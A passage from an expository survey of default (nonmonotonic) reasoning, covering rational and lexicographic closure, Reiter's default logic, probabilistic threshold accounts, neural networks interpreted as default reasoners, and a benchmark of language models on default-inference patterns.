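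Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026), in *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*, describe rational closure as a procedure that discards whole groups of rules, the least serious first, until the remaining rules are consistent with the premise. If the premise is "it is a penguin", the group containing "birds fly" must be discarded. "Birds have wings" is in the same group, so it is discarded too, although it conflicts with nothing, and one can no longer infer that the penguin has wings. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, traces this problem of blocked inheritance, also called the drowning problem, to work by Judea Pearl in 1990.

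Lexicographic closure avoids the problem by counting the violated rules in each group separately and comparing the counts for the most serious group first. The count for a less serious group matters only if there is a tie, much as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same. Daniel Lehmann, the co-author of rational closure, set out the method in 1995, and *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* credits Benferhat and colleagues with proposing it independently in 1993.

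| Situation with a penguin | Violated rules about penguins | Violated rules about birds | Level in rational closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, does not fly, has wings | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird, does not fly, has no wings | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bird, flies, has wings | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bird, flies, has no wings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not a bird, does not fly | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Not a bird, flies | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On these counts, the situation in the top row is the most normal, so penguins have wings. Unlike rational closure, lexicographic closure also supports the conclusion that a flying penguin is a bird, because a flying penguin that is not a bird violates two rules about penguins instead of one.

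Violations in each group have to be counted separately. Parent points out that a single count across all groups would treat violating a specific rule as no worse than violating a general one. An ordinary penguin and a flying penguin with wings each violate one rule, so it would no longer follow that penguins do not fly.

Lexicographic closure gives absolute priority to the more serious group of defaults, and not everyone accepts this. In *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, Lehmann considers a penguin that either flies or has no wings. Under lexicographic closure, it is a flightless bird without wings, because violating two rules about birds is less serious than violating one about penguins. A rival method based on maximum entropy treats violating both rules about birds and violating "penguins are birds" as equally bad, so it does not even support the conclusion that the animal is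 a bird. Lehmann presents this as a disagreement, not as an argument for either side.

Both closures satisfy all seven rules for default conclusions. Lexicographic closure also keeps every conclusion of rational closure, except those about premises that the rules treat as impossible. Passing every check of the seven rules therefore would not show whether exceptional kinds inherit defaults in a model's inferences.

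Lehmann and Magidor defended blocked inheritance in 1992. In their example, most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Under rational closure, we cannot infer that Jon is blond. If we later find that most short Swedes are blond, we can add that rule. But if we had presumed it from the start and then found that only half of short Swedes are blond, we could not cancel it by adding "short Swedes are not blond", because that rule would be false too. This is a good argument for someone who maintains a database of rules, but a weak one when applied to a model's tacit defaults, which nobody edits in this way.

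Lehmann and Magidor did not know whether people reason like this. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments in which people often resisted default conclusions about an individual known to break some other default. One abnormality may make people suspect others, since a bird that cannot fly might be injured. Kirkpatrick and Sterken score models against expert judgments rather than human data, so a model that had learned this reluctance from human text could score lower for it.

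In the later paper, Lehmann connects the two closures with two readings of "birds fly". On the prototypical reading, it means that typical birds fly. A penguin is not a typical bird, so we cannot infer that it has wings. On the presumptive reading, we presume that a bird flies and that it has wings unless there is evidence to the contrary, and evidence against one presumption leaves the other in place. Lehmann regards rational closure as the correct formalization of the prototypical reading and offers lexicographic closure for the presumptive one. The two readings can differ even when no exceptional kind, such as penguins, is involved. Suppose two lamps normally work and we learn that at least one is broken. On the presumptive reading, we conclude that only one is broken, while on the prototypical reading we know only that the situation is abnormal.

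The main drawback of lexicographic closure is that its conclusions depend on how the rules are written. Suppose the only rule is "birds have wings and feathers". A bird without wings breaks this rule, so we can't infer whether it has feathers. If we add "birds have feathers", which the first rule already implies, we infer by default that the wingless bird has feathers.

Adding a redundant rule can also remove a conclusion. For example, say a shop is normally open and its lights are normally on. If we learn that the shop is closed, we still conclude that the lights are on, because a closed shop with its lights on breaks one rule, while a closed shop with its lights off breaks two. The two rules imply a third, that the shop is normally open if and only if its lights are on. If we add this third rule, both cases break two rules, and we can no longer conclude that the lights are on.

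Lehmann argues that any presumptive reading has this sensitivity to how the rules are written. Rational closure does not, since adding a rule that already follows from the others changes nothing. An auditor can test for the sensitivity in stated defaults by writing the same rules in two ways. It is a serious difficulty for tacit defaults, because there is no written list of rules whose violations an auditor could count.

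### Reiter's default logic and the Nixon diamond

The two closures arrange situations in levels. The default logic of the computer scientist Raymond Reiter instead applies rules to facts one at a time. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats the results as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has the form

prerequisite : justification / consequent

A rule in default logic permits one to infer its consequent if its prerequisite is established and its justification is consistent with what one believes. "Birds fly" is written "bird : flies / flies", which means that if something is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that it flies, then one may infer that it flies. Rules like this one, whose justification is the same as their consequent, are called normal.

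Applying the rules as far as possible gives an extension, a set of beliefs that someone with these facts and rules could reasonably hold. Teng (2013), in *Sequential Thresholds*, states the exact definition. For any candidate set of beliefs E, let Γ(E) be the smallest set that

- contains the facts,
- contains everything that follows logically from its own members, and
- contains the consequent of every rule whose prerequisite is in Γ(E) and whose justification is consistent with E.

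E is an extension if E = Γ(E). The consistency test uses the finished set, so a later step cannot undermine an earlier one. Some sets of rules have no extension, such as a single rule that assumes A to conclude not-A. A set of normal rules always has at least one.

In the Nixon diamond, the facts are that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and the rules are

Quaker : pacifist / pacifist

Republican : not pacifist / not pacifist

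If we apply the rule about Quakers first, we conclude that Nixon is a pacifist. This blocks the rule about Republicans, because its justification is no longer consistent with our beliefs. If we start with the rule about Republicans, we conclude that Nixon is not a pacifist and cannot use the other rule. There are therefore two extensions. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* draws such clashes as a tree in which each branch is one order of applying the rules.

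On the cautious (or sceptical) reading, we accept only what every extension contains, so we conclude nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. On the bold (or credulous) reading, we may accept what any one extension contains, so we may take either view of Nixon, though not both at once. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, argue that reasoning about norms has to be bold, because caution would rule out too many genuine obligations. This is persuasive for someone who has two conflicting duties and must act, but nothing forces us to take a view on Nixon's pacifism.

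Both closures also leave Nixon's pacifism undecided, since each possible answer breaks one rule of the same rank. Lehmann and Magidor think this is the right result when the information is contradictory. But rational closure can discard more rules than the conflict requires. Suppose that pacifists are normally politically active, and so are non-pacifists. Nixon is politically active in both of Reiter's extensions, so even a cautious reasoner concludes that he is. Under rational closure, the conflict makes Nixon exceptional, so all the rules are discarded and nothing follows about his political activity. Lexicographic closure preserves the conclusion because it counts violations.

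Default logic is weaker than both closures when a rule's prerequisite has not been established. If we know only that someone is a Quaker, either closure implies that the person is not a Republican, because being both is exceptional. Default logic implies nothing about whether the person is a Republican, because no rule about Quakers mentions Republicans and the rule about Republicans applies only to someone known to be one. The rule Or also fails in default logic, because knowing only that A or B is true establishes neither prerequisite.

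A more serious objection is that default logic gives the wrong answer about penguins. Teng compares three pairs of rules with the same form. If birds fly and penguins do not, we should conclude that a penguin does not fly. If birds fly and animals normally do not, we should conclude that a bird flies. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, neither rule should override the other for Nixon, who was both. Default logic yields two extensions for each pair, because the rules don't include the fact that penguins are birds or that birds are animals.

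The closures handle the penguin correctly only because "penguins are birds" is among the rules. Without that rule, the defaults for birds and penguins conflict and neither counts as more specific, as with Nixon. A prompt meant to test whether a model prefers specific rules must therefore make clear which kind includes the other.

Reiter and a colleague, Giovanni Criscuolo, later proposed writing the exception into the rule:

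bird : flies and not a penguin / flies

Adding an exception to the rule that birds fly works for penguins, but the rule then needs further clauses for ostriches, injured birds and so on. Teng objects that if we have to list every exception, we might as well go back to deductive logic.

Rules with extra conditions also conflict with rational monotony. Antoniou gives the example of a football match that will take place unless there is snow in the stadium:

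football : no snow / the match takes place

From "a match is scheduled", we conclude that it will take place. We do not conclude that there is no snow, because the rule only requires that the absence of snow be consistent with what we know. If we then learn that there is snow, we withdraw the conclusion that the match will take place. Rational monotony forbids withdrawing it, because we had not concluded that there was no snow. Lehmann shows that even one isolated rule of this kind breaks rational monotony, and takes this as a reason to use only normal rules. It could equally be a reason to doubt rational monotony. A model behaves sensibly if it answers "yes" to whether the match will take place, "I can't tell" to whether there is snow, and "no" to the first question once it learns of snow.

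### Defaults as high probabilities

Courts presume that defendants are innocent as a matter of policy, and would do so even if most were guilty. Antoniou calls this no-risk reasoning, because the alternative to the default could be disastrous even when it is more probable. "Birds fly" looks more like a claim about probability than a policy, and the simplest way to formalize it as one is to let A ▷ C hold whenever P(C | A) is at least some threshold t. The corresponding view of belief is called the Lockean thesis.

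Suppose that t is 0.85, that 90% of birds fly and 90% sing, and that the two are independent. Then birds normally fly and birds normally sing, but only 81% do both, so "birds normally fly and sing" is false, which violates And.

The lottery paradox shows that combining the And rule with a probability threshold leads to contradiction. Take a fair lottery with seven tickets, exactly one of which wins. Each ticket has a probability of 6/7, or about 0.857, of losing. If that meets the threshold, we conclude of each ticket separately that it will lose. By And, we then conclude that all seven will lose, although we know that one will win. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold below 1.

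A threshold can also violate cautious monotony. Suppose that the threshold is 85%, that 86% of birds fly and 86% sing, and that every bird does at least one of the two. Then 72% do both, and among birds that sing, 0.72 / 0.86, or about 84%, fly. Learning that a bird sings, which we already expected, therefore lowers the probability that it flies to below the threshold. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, consider five principles about how beliefs should change. They find that threshold beliefs satisfy only the principle that we never reverse a belief on learning something we already believed, and only if the threshold is above about 0.62.

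The working definition of a tacit default also uses a threshold, so a model can have the tacit defaults "birds fly" and "birds sing" without having the default "birds fly and sing". The method of measurement can produce this gap, so an auditor who finds it has not necessarily found an error in the model.

In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson accepts that the And rule is unreliable under uncertainty but keeps it as a "lossy" rule. The loss is limited, because if each of n conclusions has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − nε. If the threshold is 0.9, the conjunction of two conclusions at 0.95 therefore meets it, but the conjunction of ten may not.

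Accepting every sentence whose probability exceeds a threshold does not always violate the And rule. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) establishes the exact conditions under which beliefs defined this way are closed under logical consequence. For example, they are closed if the threshold is above one half and a single situation has a probability above it. Every accepted sentence is then true in that situation, so their conjunctions are true there too and also exceed the threshold.

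The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a stricter test: a belief must stay probable whatever information compatible with it one learns. Mierzewski (2025) shows in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* that the resulting beliefs respect And but satisfy only a very weak version of Or. The test can also be too demanding. Goodman and Salow report that if someone flips a coin until it lands heads, the only informative belief the test allows about the number of flips is that there will be one.

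### Repairing the threshold with odds

A different repair compares situations with each other instead of comparing each sentence with a threshold. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed it in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (2012). Choose a number k of at least 1, and count situation w as more normal than situation v if and only if

P(w) > k × P(v)

A situation w beats a situation v if the odds of w against v are better than k to 1. A ▷ C holds if C is true in every A-situation that no other A-situation beats.

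In the example of flying and singing, the four situations have these probabilities:

| | Sings | Does not sing |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Does not fly | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If k is 5, the situation in which the bird both flies and sings is the only one not ruled out, since the odds in its favor against each of the others are at least 9 to 1. We conclude that the bird flies, that it sings, and that it does both. If k is 10, odds of 9 to 1 are not enough. Only the situation in which the bird does neither is ruled out, so we conclude just that the bird flies or sings. The And rule holds in both cases, because all the conclusions come from the same set of remaining situations. In the lottery, no ticket is more likely to win than any other, so no situation is ruled out and the paradox does not arise.

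The relation "more than k times as probable as" is transitive, but it leaves many pairs of situations incomparable. The first six rules hold for it, as they do for other orderings of this kind.

Rational monotony fails. In the coin example with k = 100, the first head comes on flip 1 with probability 1/2, on flip 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Flip 1 is 64 times as probable as flip 7 and 128 times as probable as flip 8, so we conclude that the first head will come within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, the comparison starts again from flip 2, and flip 8 becomes possible. We then have to give up "within seven flips", even though we had no expectation about the first flip for tails to contradict. Goodman and Salow think beliefs about the coin should change this way. Lin and Kelly also proved theorems against rational monotony as a rule for reasoning under uncertainty in *A geo-logical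 solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (2012).

The repair can also support improbable conclusions. In another example from Goodman and Salow, a deck about to be drawn from is fair with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise consists of 52 aces of spades. If we distinguish situations by both the deck and the card drawn, each situation with the fair deck has a probability of 0.9 / 52, or about 0.017. The trick deck gives only one situation, with a probability of 0.1, which is almost six times as high. With k at 5, we therefore conclude that the deck is a trick deck, even though the probability of that is only 0.1. If we distinguish only "fair" from "trick", the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "fair", and we conclude that the deck is fair.

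The result therefore depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, which is a practical problem with language models. A long answer has a vast number of possible wordings, each with a tiny probability, and usually no wording is much more probable than all the others. An auditor has to group the wordings, for instance into stories in which the bird flies and stories in which it does not, and a different grouping can yield a different default.

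Goodman and Salow prefer a third method, which they also use in *Knowledge from Probability* (2021). It keeps possibilities, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold, so no conclusion can be improbable. But it violates Cut, because learning something we already believe can give us a new belief. With a threshold of 0.99, we again believe that the first head will come within seven flips. If we then learn that it did, we conclude that it came within six.

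| Method | And | Cut | Cautious monotony | Rational monotony | Are all conclusions probable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each sentence | fails | fails | fails | fails | yes |
| Odds between situations (Lin and Kelly) | holds | holds | holds | fails | no |
| Most probable situations up to a total (Goodman and Salow) | holds | fails | holds | fails | yes |

Rational monotony is hard to combine with probabilities. Someone who learns a new fact can revise their beliefs directly, or update their probabilities and then work out what to believe. Ideally, both routes lead to the same beliefs. Mierzewski cites a proof by Kelly and Lin that, under plausible assumptions, no method in the standard theory of belief revision, where revision obeys rational monotony, achieves this. If a language model's answers reflect probabilities that it updates roughly correctly, some of its yes-or-no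 answers will probably violate rational monotony even when it reasons well.

### Questions that separate the accounts

Four questions are enough to tell apart the two closures and the two readings of default logic. The table applies when the prompt states the rules about penguins, wings, Quakers and Republicans, and Reiter's rules are all normal.

| Known fact and question | Rational closure | Lexicographic closure | Default logic, cautious | Default logic, bold |
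|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a penguin. Does it have wings? | unknown | yes | yes | yes |
| It is a penguin. Does it fly? | no | no | unknown | yes or no |
| Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. Is Nixon a pacifist? | unknown | unknown | unknown | yes or no |
| Ann is a Quaker. Is Ann a Republican? | no | no | unknown | unknown |

A test must use invented names and allow the answer "unknown", because a forced choice makes a cautious model look bold. A bold model should answer follow-up questions consistently with its first conclusion about Nixon, but it may reach the opposite conclusion in a new conversation or when the prompt lists the rules in a different order.

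The accounts based on probability differ most clearly on long conjunctions and on information that the model already expected. If a model applies a threshold to each sentence, it will accept ten separate conclusions about a bird but reject the claim that all ten are true. If the ten are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, their conjunction has a probability of only about 0.6. If the model compares odds, it will accept the conjunction too, and learning something it had already concluded will not change its other answers. But it will sometimes withdraw a conclusion after learning a fact it had no expectation about, such as the coin's first tail. A model that uses Goodman and Salow's method will also accept the conjunction, but it can draw a new, stronger conclusion when one of its existing conclusions is confirmed.

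## Neural networks described as default reasoners

A neural network consists of units, each with a numerical activity, and weighted connections through which units raise or lower each other's activity. Training adjusts the weights. Gärdenfors regards the trained weights as an implicit representation of the network's expectations. On this view, a logician can describe a network as drawing default inferences even though it contains no sentences such as "birds fly" and nobody gave it a rule.

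*Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) gives a reason to want such descriptions. It reports that language models do much better than logical formalizations on tests of common sense, and suggests that understanding what networks have learned could reveal the limits of those formalizations.

### Networks that settle

The idea goes back to Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inference, expectations, and neural networks*, and to Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*. Balkenius and Gärdenfors consider networks whose units keep influencing each other until their activities, which range from 0 to 1, stop changing. An input pattern plays the part of the premise and the settled state plays the part of the conclusions. If A and B are patterns of activity, and [A] is the state the network reaches while something holds every unit at or above its level in A,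 then

A ▷ B if and only if every unit is at least as active in [A] as in B

Without the hold, a network may switch off part of its own input, which would amount to rejecting the premise.

The definition works only if the network settles. A 1983 theorem by Cohen and Grossberg guarantees this for a large class of networks in which every connection has the same weight in both directions. The weights must also stay fixed while the activities change.

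A simplified version of an example from the paper has three units, labelled "bird", "flies" and "penguin". A connection of weight +1 joins "bird" and "flies", and one of weight −2 joins "penguin" and "flies". A unit switches on if its total input is positive. If we hold "bird" on, "flies" receives +1 and switches on. If we hold both "bird" and "penguin" on, "flies" receives 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off, so adding a premise has removed the conclusion. This depends on the negative weight, because with only positive weights, more input could never switch a unit off. *Neural logic programs and neural nets* (2024) also distinguishes networks of on-off units with negative weights from those without, and gives the ones with negative weights a semantics borrowed from logic programming.

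An inactive "flies" unit represents only the absence of positive information about flying. The network would need another unit, "does not fly", to represent the conclusion that penguins do not fly. Because the weights are equal in both directions, holding only "flies" on sends +1 to "bird" and switches it on. The network therefore infers that whatever flies is a bird, which the three rules about birds and penguins do not support. A larger network could block this inference with further units.

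Reflexivity and And always hold because the settled state includes the input, and a state that includes two patterns includes their combination. Cut and cautious monotony can fail. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give a counterexample with four units in which units 1 and 4 activate each other, so under these two rules both inputs should support the same conclusions. But unit 1 also excites unit 2, unit 4 also excites unit 3, and units 2 and 3 strongly inhibit each other. Whichever of units 2 and 3 receives its input first keeps the other inactive, so the conclusions depend on whether the activity started in unit 1 or unit 4.

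The lock arises because each unit adds up its inputs. In networks with "shunting", a positive input has less effect the closer a unit is to its maximum, and a negative input has less effect the closer it is to zero, so neither can completely cancel the other. With shunting, the four units reached the same state whether the input was unit 1, unit 4 or both. Balkenius and Gärdenfors saw this behavior in every shunting network they simulated, but they did not prove that all such networks behave this way.

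The rule Or fails because the "disjunction" of two patterns keeps only the activity they share. Suppose units 1 and 3 each excite unit 4 strongly, while unit 2 inhibits it weakly. The patterns "1 and 2" and "3 and 2" both activate unit 4, but their disjunction is unit 2 alone, which does not activate it. The fault may lie more in this definition of disjunction than in the networks, because knowing what two cases have in common is less informative than knowing that one of them holds.

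Other work from the period connects networks to written defaults more directly. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, attaches a numerical penalty to each assumption. He shows that this "penalty logic" can describe every symmetric network, and that a symmetric network can implement every sentence of the logic. Blutner (2004), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks*, also interprets network activity as nonmonotonic inference. An abstract titled *Nonmonotonic logic and neural networks* states that Hopfield networks, a symmetric type, correspond strictly to a system of defaults with numerical weights.

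### Ordering inputs by activation

Most networks that classify images or data do not settle in this way. A multilayer perceptron passes its input through successive layers of units to an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the connection weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function φ to the sum.

The logicians Laura Giordano, Valentina Gliozzi and Daniele Theseider Dupré developed a way to read defaults off trained networks. They began with self-organising maps, which learn categories without labelled examples, and counted an input as more typical of a category the closer it was to the map's representation of that category. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, extended the method to multilayer perceptrons. It has four steps:

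1. Choose a finite set of inputs, such as the training or test set.
2. Treat each unit of interest as a category C, and run the network on every input to record how active the unit becomes.
3. Count input x as more typical of C than input y if x activates the unit more strongly. The typical Cs are the inputs with the highest activation, provided it is above zero.
4. To check "typical Cs are Ds", look at whether all the typical Cs are also Ds.

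In the graded version, the activation is the degree to which an input belongs to the category. "Typical Cs are Ds to degree 0.6" means that every typical C belongs to D to a degree of at least 0.6. In the experiments, the degree of "D and E" is the smaller of the two degrees, the degree of "D or E" is the larger, and the degree of "not D" is 1 minus the degree of D.

Unlike a ranked model, which puts all situations in one order of normality, this semantics has a separate order for each category, because a typical horse may be a very untypical zebra. The version without degrees combines these orders to evaluate other statements. An input beats another if it is at least as typical for every chosen category and more typical for at least one. The combined order satisfies the first six of the seven rules for default conclusions, but rational monotony can fail. An invented example with three images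 shows how:

| Image | "Horse" activation | "Zebra" activation | Tall animal? | Outdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Image 1 beats image 2, and image 3 neither beats nor loses to either. The unbeaten images, 1 and 3, both show a tall animal, so by default the animal is tall. Image 3 is outdoors, so the defaults don't rule out an outdoor picture. But if we learn that the picture is outdoors, only images 2 and 3 remain. Neither beats the other, and image 2 doesn't show a tall animal, so we can no longer conclude that the animal is tall.

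The graded version derives a new order from each premise instead of combining existing orders. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) finds that this version satisfies most rules of preferential reasoning, depending on how one translates the rules into degrees and computes "and", "or" and "if".

### Reading the weights as conditionals

The four steps leave out how the network computes its activations. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also translate the connections into defaults. A connection of weight w from unit D to unit C becomes "typical Cs are Ds" with weight w. A negative weight counts against the statement.

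*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) illustrates such weights with two birds, Reddy and Opus. The last two columns show the degree to which each bird has the property.

| Weighted conditional | Weight | Reddy | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical birds fly | +20 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical birds have wings | +50 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical birds have feathers | +50 | 1 | 1 |
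| Typical penguins are birds | +100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Typical penguins fly | −70 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical penguins are black | +50 | 0 | 0.8 |

Multiplying and adding gives Reddy a score of 120 as a bird and Opus a score of 100. As penguins, Reddy scores 100 − 70 = 30 and Opus scores 80 + 40 = 120. Reddy is therefore a more typical bird than Opus but a less typical penguin.

To connect these scores with a network, one requires that the degree to which x is a C equal φ of x's score for C:

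C(x) = φ(w₁D₁(x) + w₂D₂(x) + … + wₙDₙ(x))

A unit computes its activity by this same equation, if we treat the constant as one more weighted input. The activations of a trained perceptron therefore satisfy the conditionals read off its weights, in the sense that the order by activation matches the order by score. Giordano and Theseider Dupré proved this for activation functions that always increase and take values above 0 and up to 1. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) gives the S-shaped sigmoid function as an example. Later versions of the semantics also allow functions that are flat in places.

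The theorem shows that the translation is accurate, but it gives little reason to think the network reasons with conditionals, since the translation restates the network's own arithmetic. A single weight also does not establish a default. "Typical penguins are black, +50" means blackness adds to the penguin score, but typical penguins might still not be black if other properties outweighed it. To check whether the default holds, an auditor has to compute the combined effect of all the weights.

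### The experiments

The smallest networks learned to sort descriptions of robots. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022) took two of them from a standard set of test problems. Each had 17 yes-or-no inputs, which encoded six features such as head shape and jacket colour. One network had three hidden units (units between input and output) and had learned perfectly that a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. The check confirmed that typical members satisfy this rule and rejected two stricter rules, each leaving out part of the original, so the network had learned the whole rule. Each check of the main rule took less than ten seconds.

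The other network had two hidden units and was trained on data with some wrong labels. It excluded some robots that belonged to the class. The statement "typical non-members break the rule" was therefore false when activations were rounded to 0 or 1, but true when they were rounded to the nearest fifth, because those robots then no longer counted as typical non-members. A typicality statement can thus be true of a network that makes mistakes, provided the mistakes are not among its most confident answers.

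Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models*, studied a larger network that classifies faces as surprised, afraid, happy or angry. They used software to measure the strength of facial muscle movements in 5,975 photographs and fed these measurements to the network, which had three hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units. They then checked statements, with degrees in fifths, against the 1,194 photographs in the test set, 255 of which counted as typical happy faces. "Typical happy faces smile to degree 3/5" had one counterexample, while the same statement with degree 4/5 had 35, or about 14%. The 3/5 statement matches what psychologists say about happy faces, which is some evidence that the network relies on sensible features.

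This check covers only the photographs in the test set. In *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2023) used a smaller network that recognises only happiness and considered all 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations of 17 muscle movements, each present or absent. Among the 1,446 combinations that counted as typical happiness, four included neither raised cheeks nor a smile, and none of these four occurs in the data set. The inputs that activate a unit most strongly may therefore be ones that people would never find typical, and a check on real photographs would not reveal this.

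### What each method requires

An auditor can check a statement on a chosen set of inputs without the network's weights. To check "typical happy faces smile", the auditor needs the muscle measurements and the strength of the "happy" output, because a label alone would not identify the typical cases. Statements about hidden units also require access to activity inside the network. Bartoli and others have a procedure for such checks that runs in polynomial time.

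Proving a statement for all possible inputs, by contrast, uses the weights of the whole network. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) shows that this task is at least as hard as the standard hard problems of logic, such as deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together. The paper's solver nevertheless handled artificial examples comparable to networks with hundreds of units and up to 10⁸⁰ possible inputs. An auditor could have checked the happiness network without its weights by running it on all 131,072 inputs and comparing the outputs, but this is impossible with 10⁸⁰ inputs.

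### How far this carries over to language models

No published work appears to apply the typicality semantics to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Giordano and Theseider Dupré left open whether weights can be read as conditionals in networks other than multilayer perceptrons.

The main obstacle is attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly the representation of one word affects that of another. A transformer recomputes these strengths for every prompt. *The Topos of Transformer Networks* (2024) contrasts this with simpler networks that apply one fixed linear function throughout a region of inputs, whereas a transformer's linear function changes at every point, so there is no fixed number to attach to "typical penguins fly". Transformers also contain perceptron layers with fixed weights, but the units in these layers often match no category that people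 have a word for, and some common activation functions can fall below zero, which the theorem does not allow.

The results about settling networks don't carry over to transformers either, because a transformer's connections are not symmetric and it does not run until its activities stop changing. A prompt, like a held input, stays available while the model writes, but nothing forces the answer to agree with it, so an auditor would have to test even reflexivity.

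The ordering of inputs is easier to transfer because it needs only outputs. An auditor could describe a hundred animals to a language model, ask whether each is a bird and whether it flies, and record the probability of "yes". The animals with the highest probability of being a bird would count as the typical birds. But a capable model will be almost certain that a penguin is a bird, so penguins could tie with robins for the highest probability. "Typical birds fly" would then be false under this ordering, even if the model assumes that an unspecified bird flies. The method measures confidence that something belongs to a category, which here differs from typicality.

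The result would also depend on the list of animals. An image classifier's test set is a natural set of inputs, but there is no equally natural list of descriptions for open-ended text. If the list contained mostly flightless birds, the typical birds might be flightless too. Rewording the question could also change the order, particularly among animals with nearly equal probabilities.

A deeper difference is that a statement such as "Typical happy faces smile" is an outside observer's summary of the emotion network's classifications, not an inference the network makes. The network receives a full set of muscle measurements and produces an emotion. It never receives "happy" as a premise and infers a smile. A language model can receive the premise alone, since a prompt can state that Tweety is a bird and leave everything else open. In this respect it is closer to the networks of 1991, which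 fill in what the input leaves out, and an auditor can test directly what the model infers about Tweety.

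## Experiments that state the rule in the prompt

When the prompt states the rules, experimenters can use a logic to determine the correct answers and a program to grade thousands of responses. The scores then depend on which logic they chose, and measure only how well the model reasons with stated defaults. A model could answer every question about invented animals correctly and still assume that nurses are women when the prompt doesn't say so.

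### Twenty patterns and an answer key

Kirkpatrick and Sterken took 20 patterns of inference from the literature on nonmonotonic logic and prepared 20 questions for each. They wrote one question per pattern by hand, generated the rest with Claude 2, and corrected them where necessary. A typical question gives the premises "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", and asks whether we can "defeasibly infer" that David has a tail. The model being tested may answer only "yes" or "no". A matching set of questions replaces the real kinds with nonsense ones, such as zarpies that live in the ocean.

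Four of the patterns look like this:

| Pattern | Premises | Proposed conclusion | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clash of defaults | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not pacifists. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. | Nixon is a pacifist. | no |
| Specificity | Birds fly. Penguins don't fly. All penguins are birds. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety doesn't fly. | yes |
| Independence | Dogs are hairy. Dogs have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy. | yes |
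| Someone else's exception | Dogs have a tail. David and Chuck are dogs. Chuck does not have a tail. | David has a tail. | yes |

In the first row, "no" means only that the premises do not support the conclusion. Fido is exceptional only in the number of his legs, so the default about hair should still apply to him. Chuck is an exception too, but that is no reason to doubt that David has a tail.

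The main results cover 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken regard as uncontroversial, including all four in the table, but formal accounts of defaults disagree about two of these, independence and specificity. A model that followed rational closure perfectly would get every independence question wrong, because under rational closure Fido's missing leg stops every default about dogs from applying to Fido. A model that used Reiter's normal rules cautiously would get every specificity question wrong.

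Another problem is that the expected answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always said "yes" would score about 80%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken give 50% as the score for guessing, which is right for a model that answers at random but too low for one that tends to say "yes".

| Model | Score when answering directly | Change with worked examples | Change with step-by-step prompting |
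|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −6.8 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | +2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7% | +2.3 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +16.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | −1.0 | −41.5 |
| Code Llama 34B | 6.5% | +13.8 | +62.8 |

Seven of the 28 models scored above 90%. The best models did not simply agree with every conclusion, because a model cannot reach 96% without rejecting most of the conclusions that it should reject. The 11 models between 78% and 89% are less impressive, because four of them scored about what a model would get by always answering "yes". Even the strong models differed on problems where defaults conflict. The Claude models that did well overall scored above 80% on these problems, while models in the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100%.

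All 28 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores do not show what current models can do. Size did not reliably predict scores among the 28, since Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B.

Replacing real kinds with nonsense ones made little difference. The rates at which models said "yes" to the two versions correlated at 0.95, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken take as evidence that the models responded to logical form rather than familiar words. Their resampling check, with 5 to 20 questions per pattern, gave a correlation of only about 0.72, so 0.95 may be too high.

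### Explaining before answering

In step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting, the model explains its reasoning before it answers. This lowered the average score by 11.14 percentage points among the 18 models that had scored above 75%, although developers had expected it to help.

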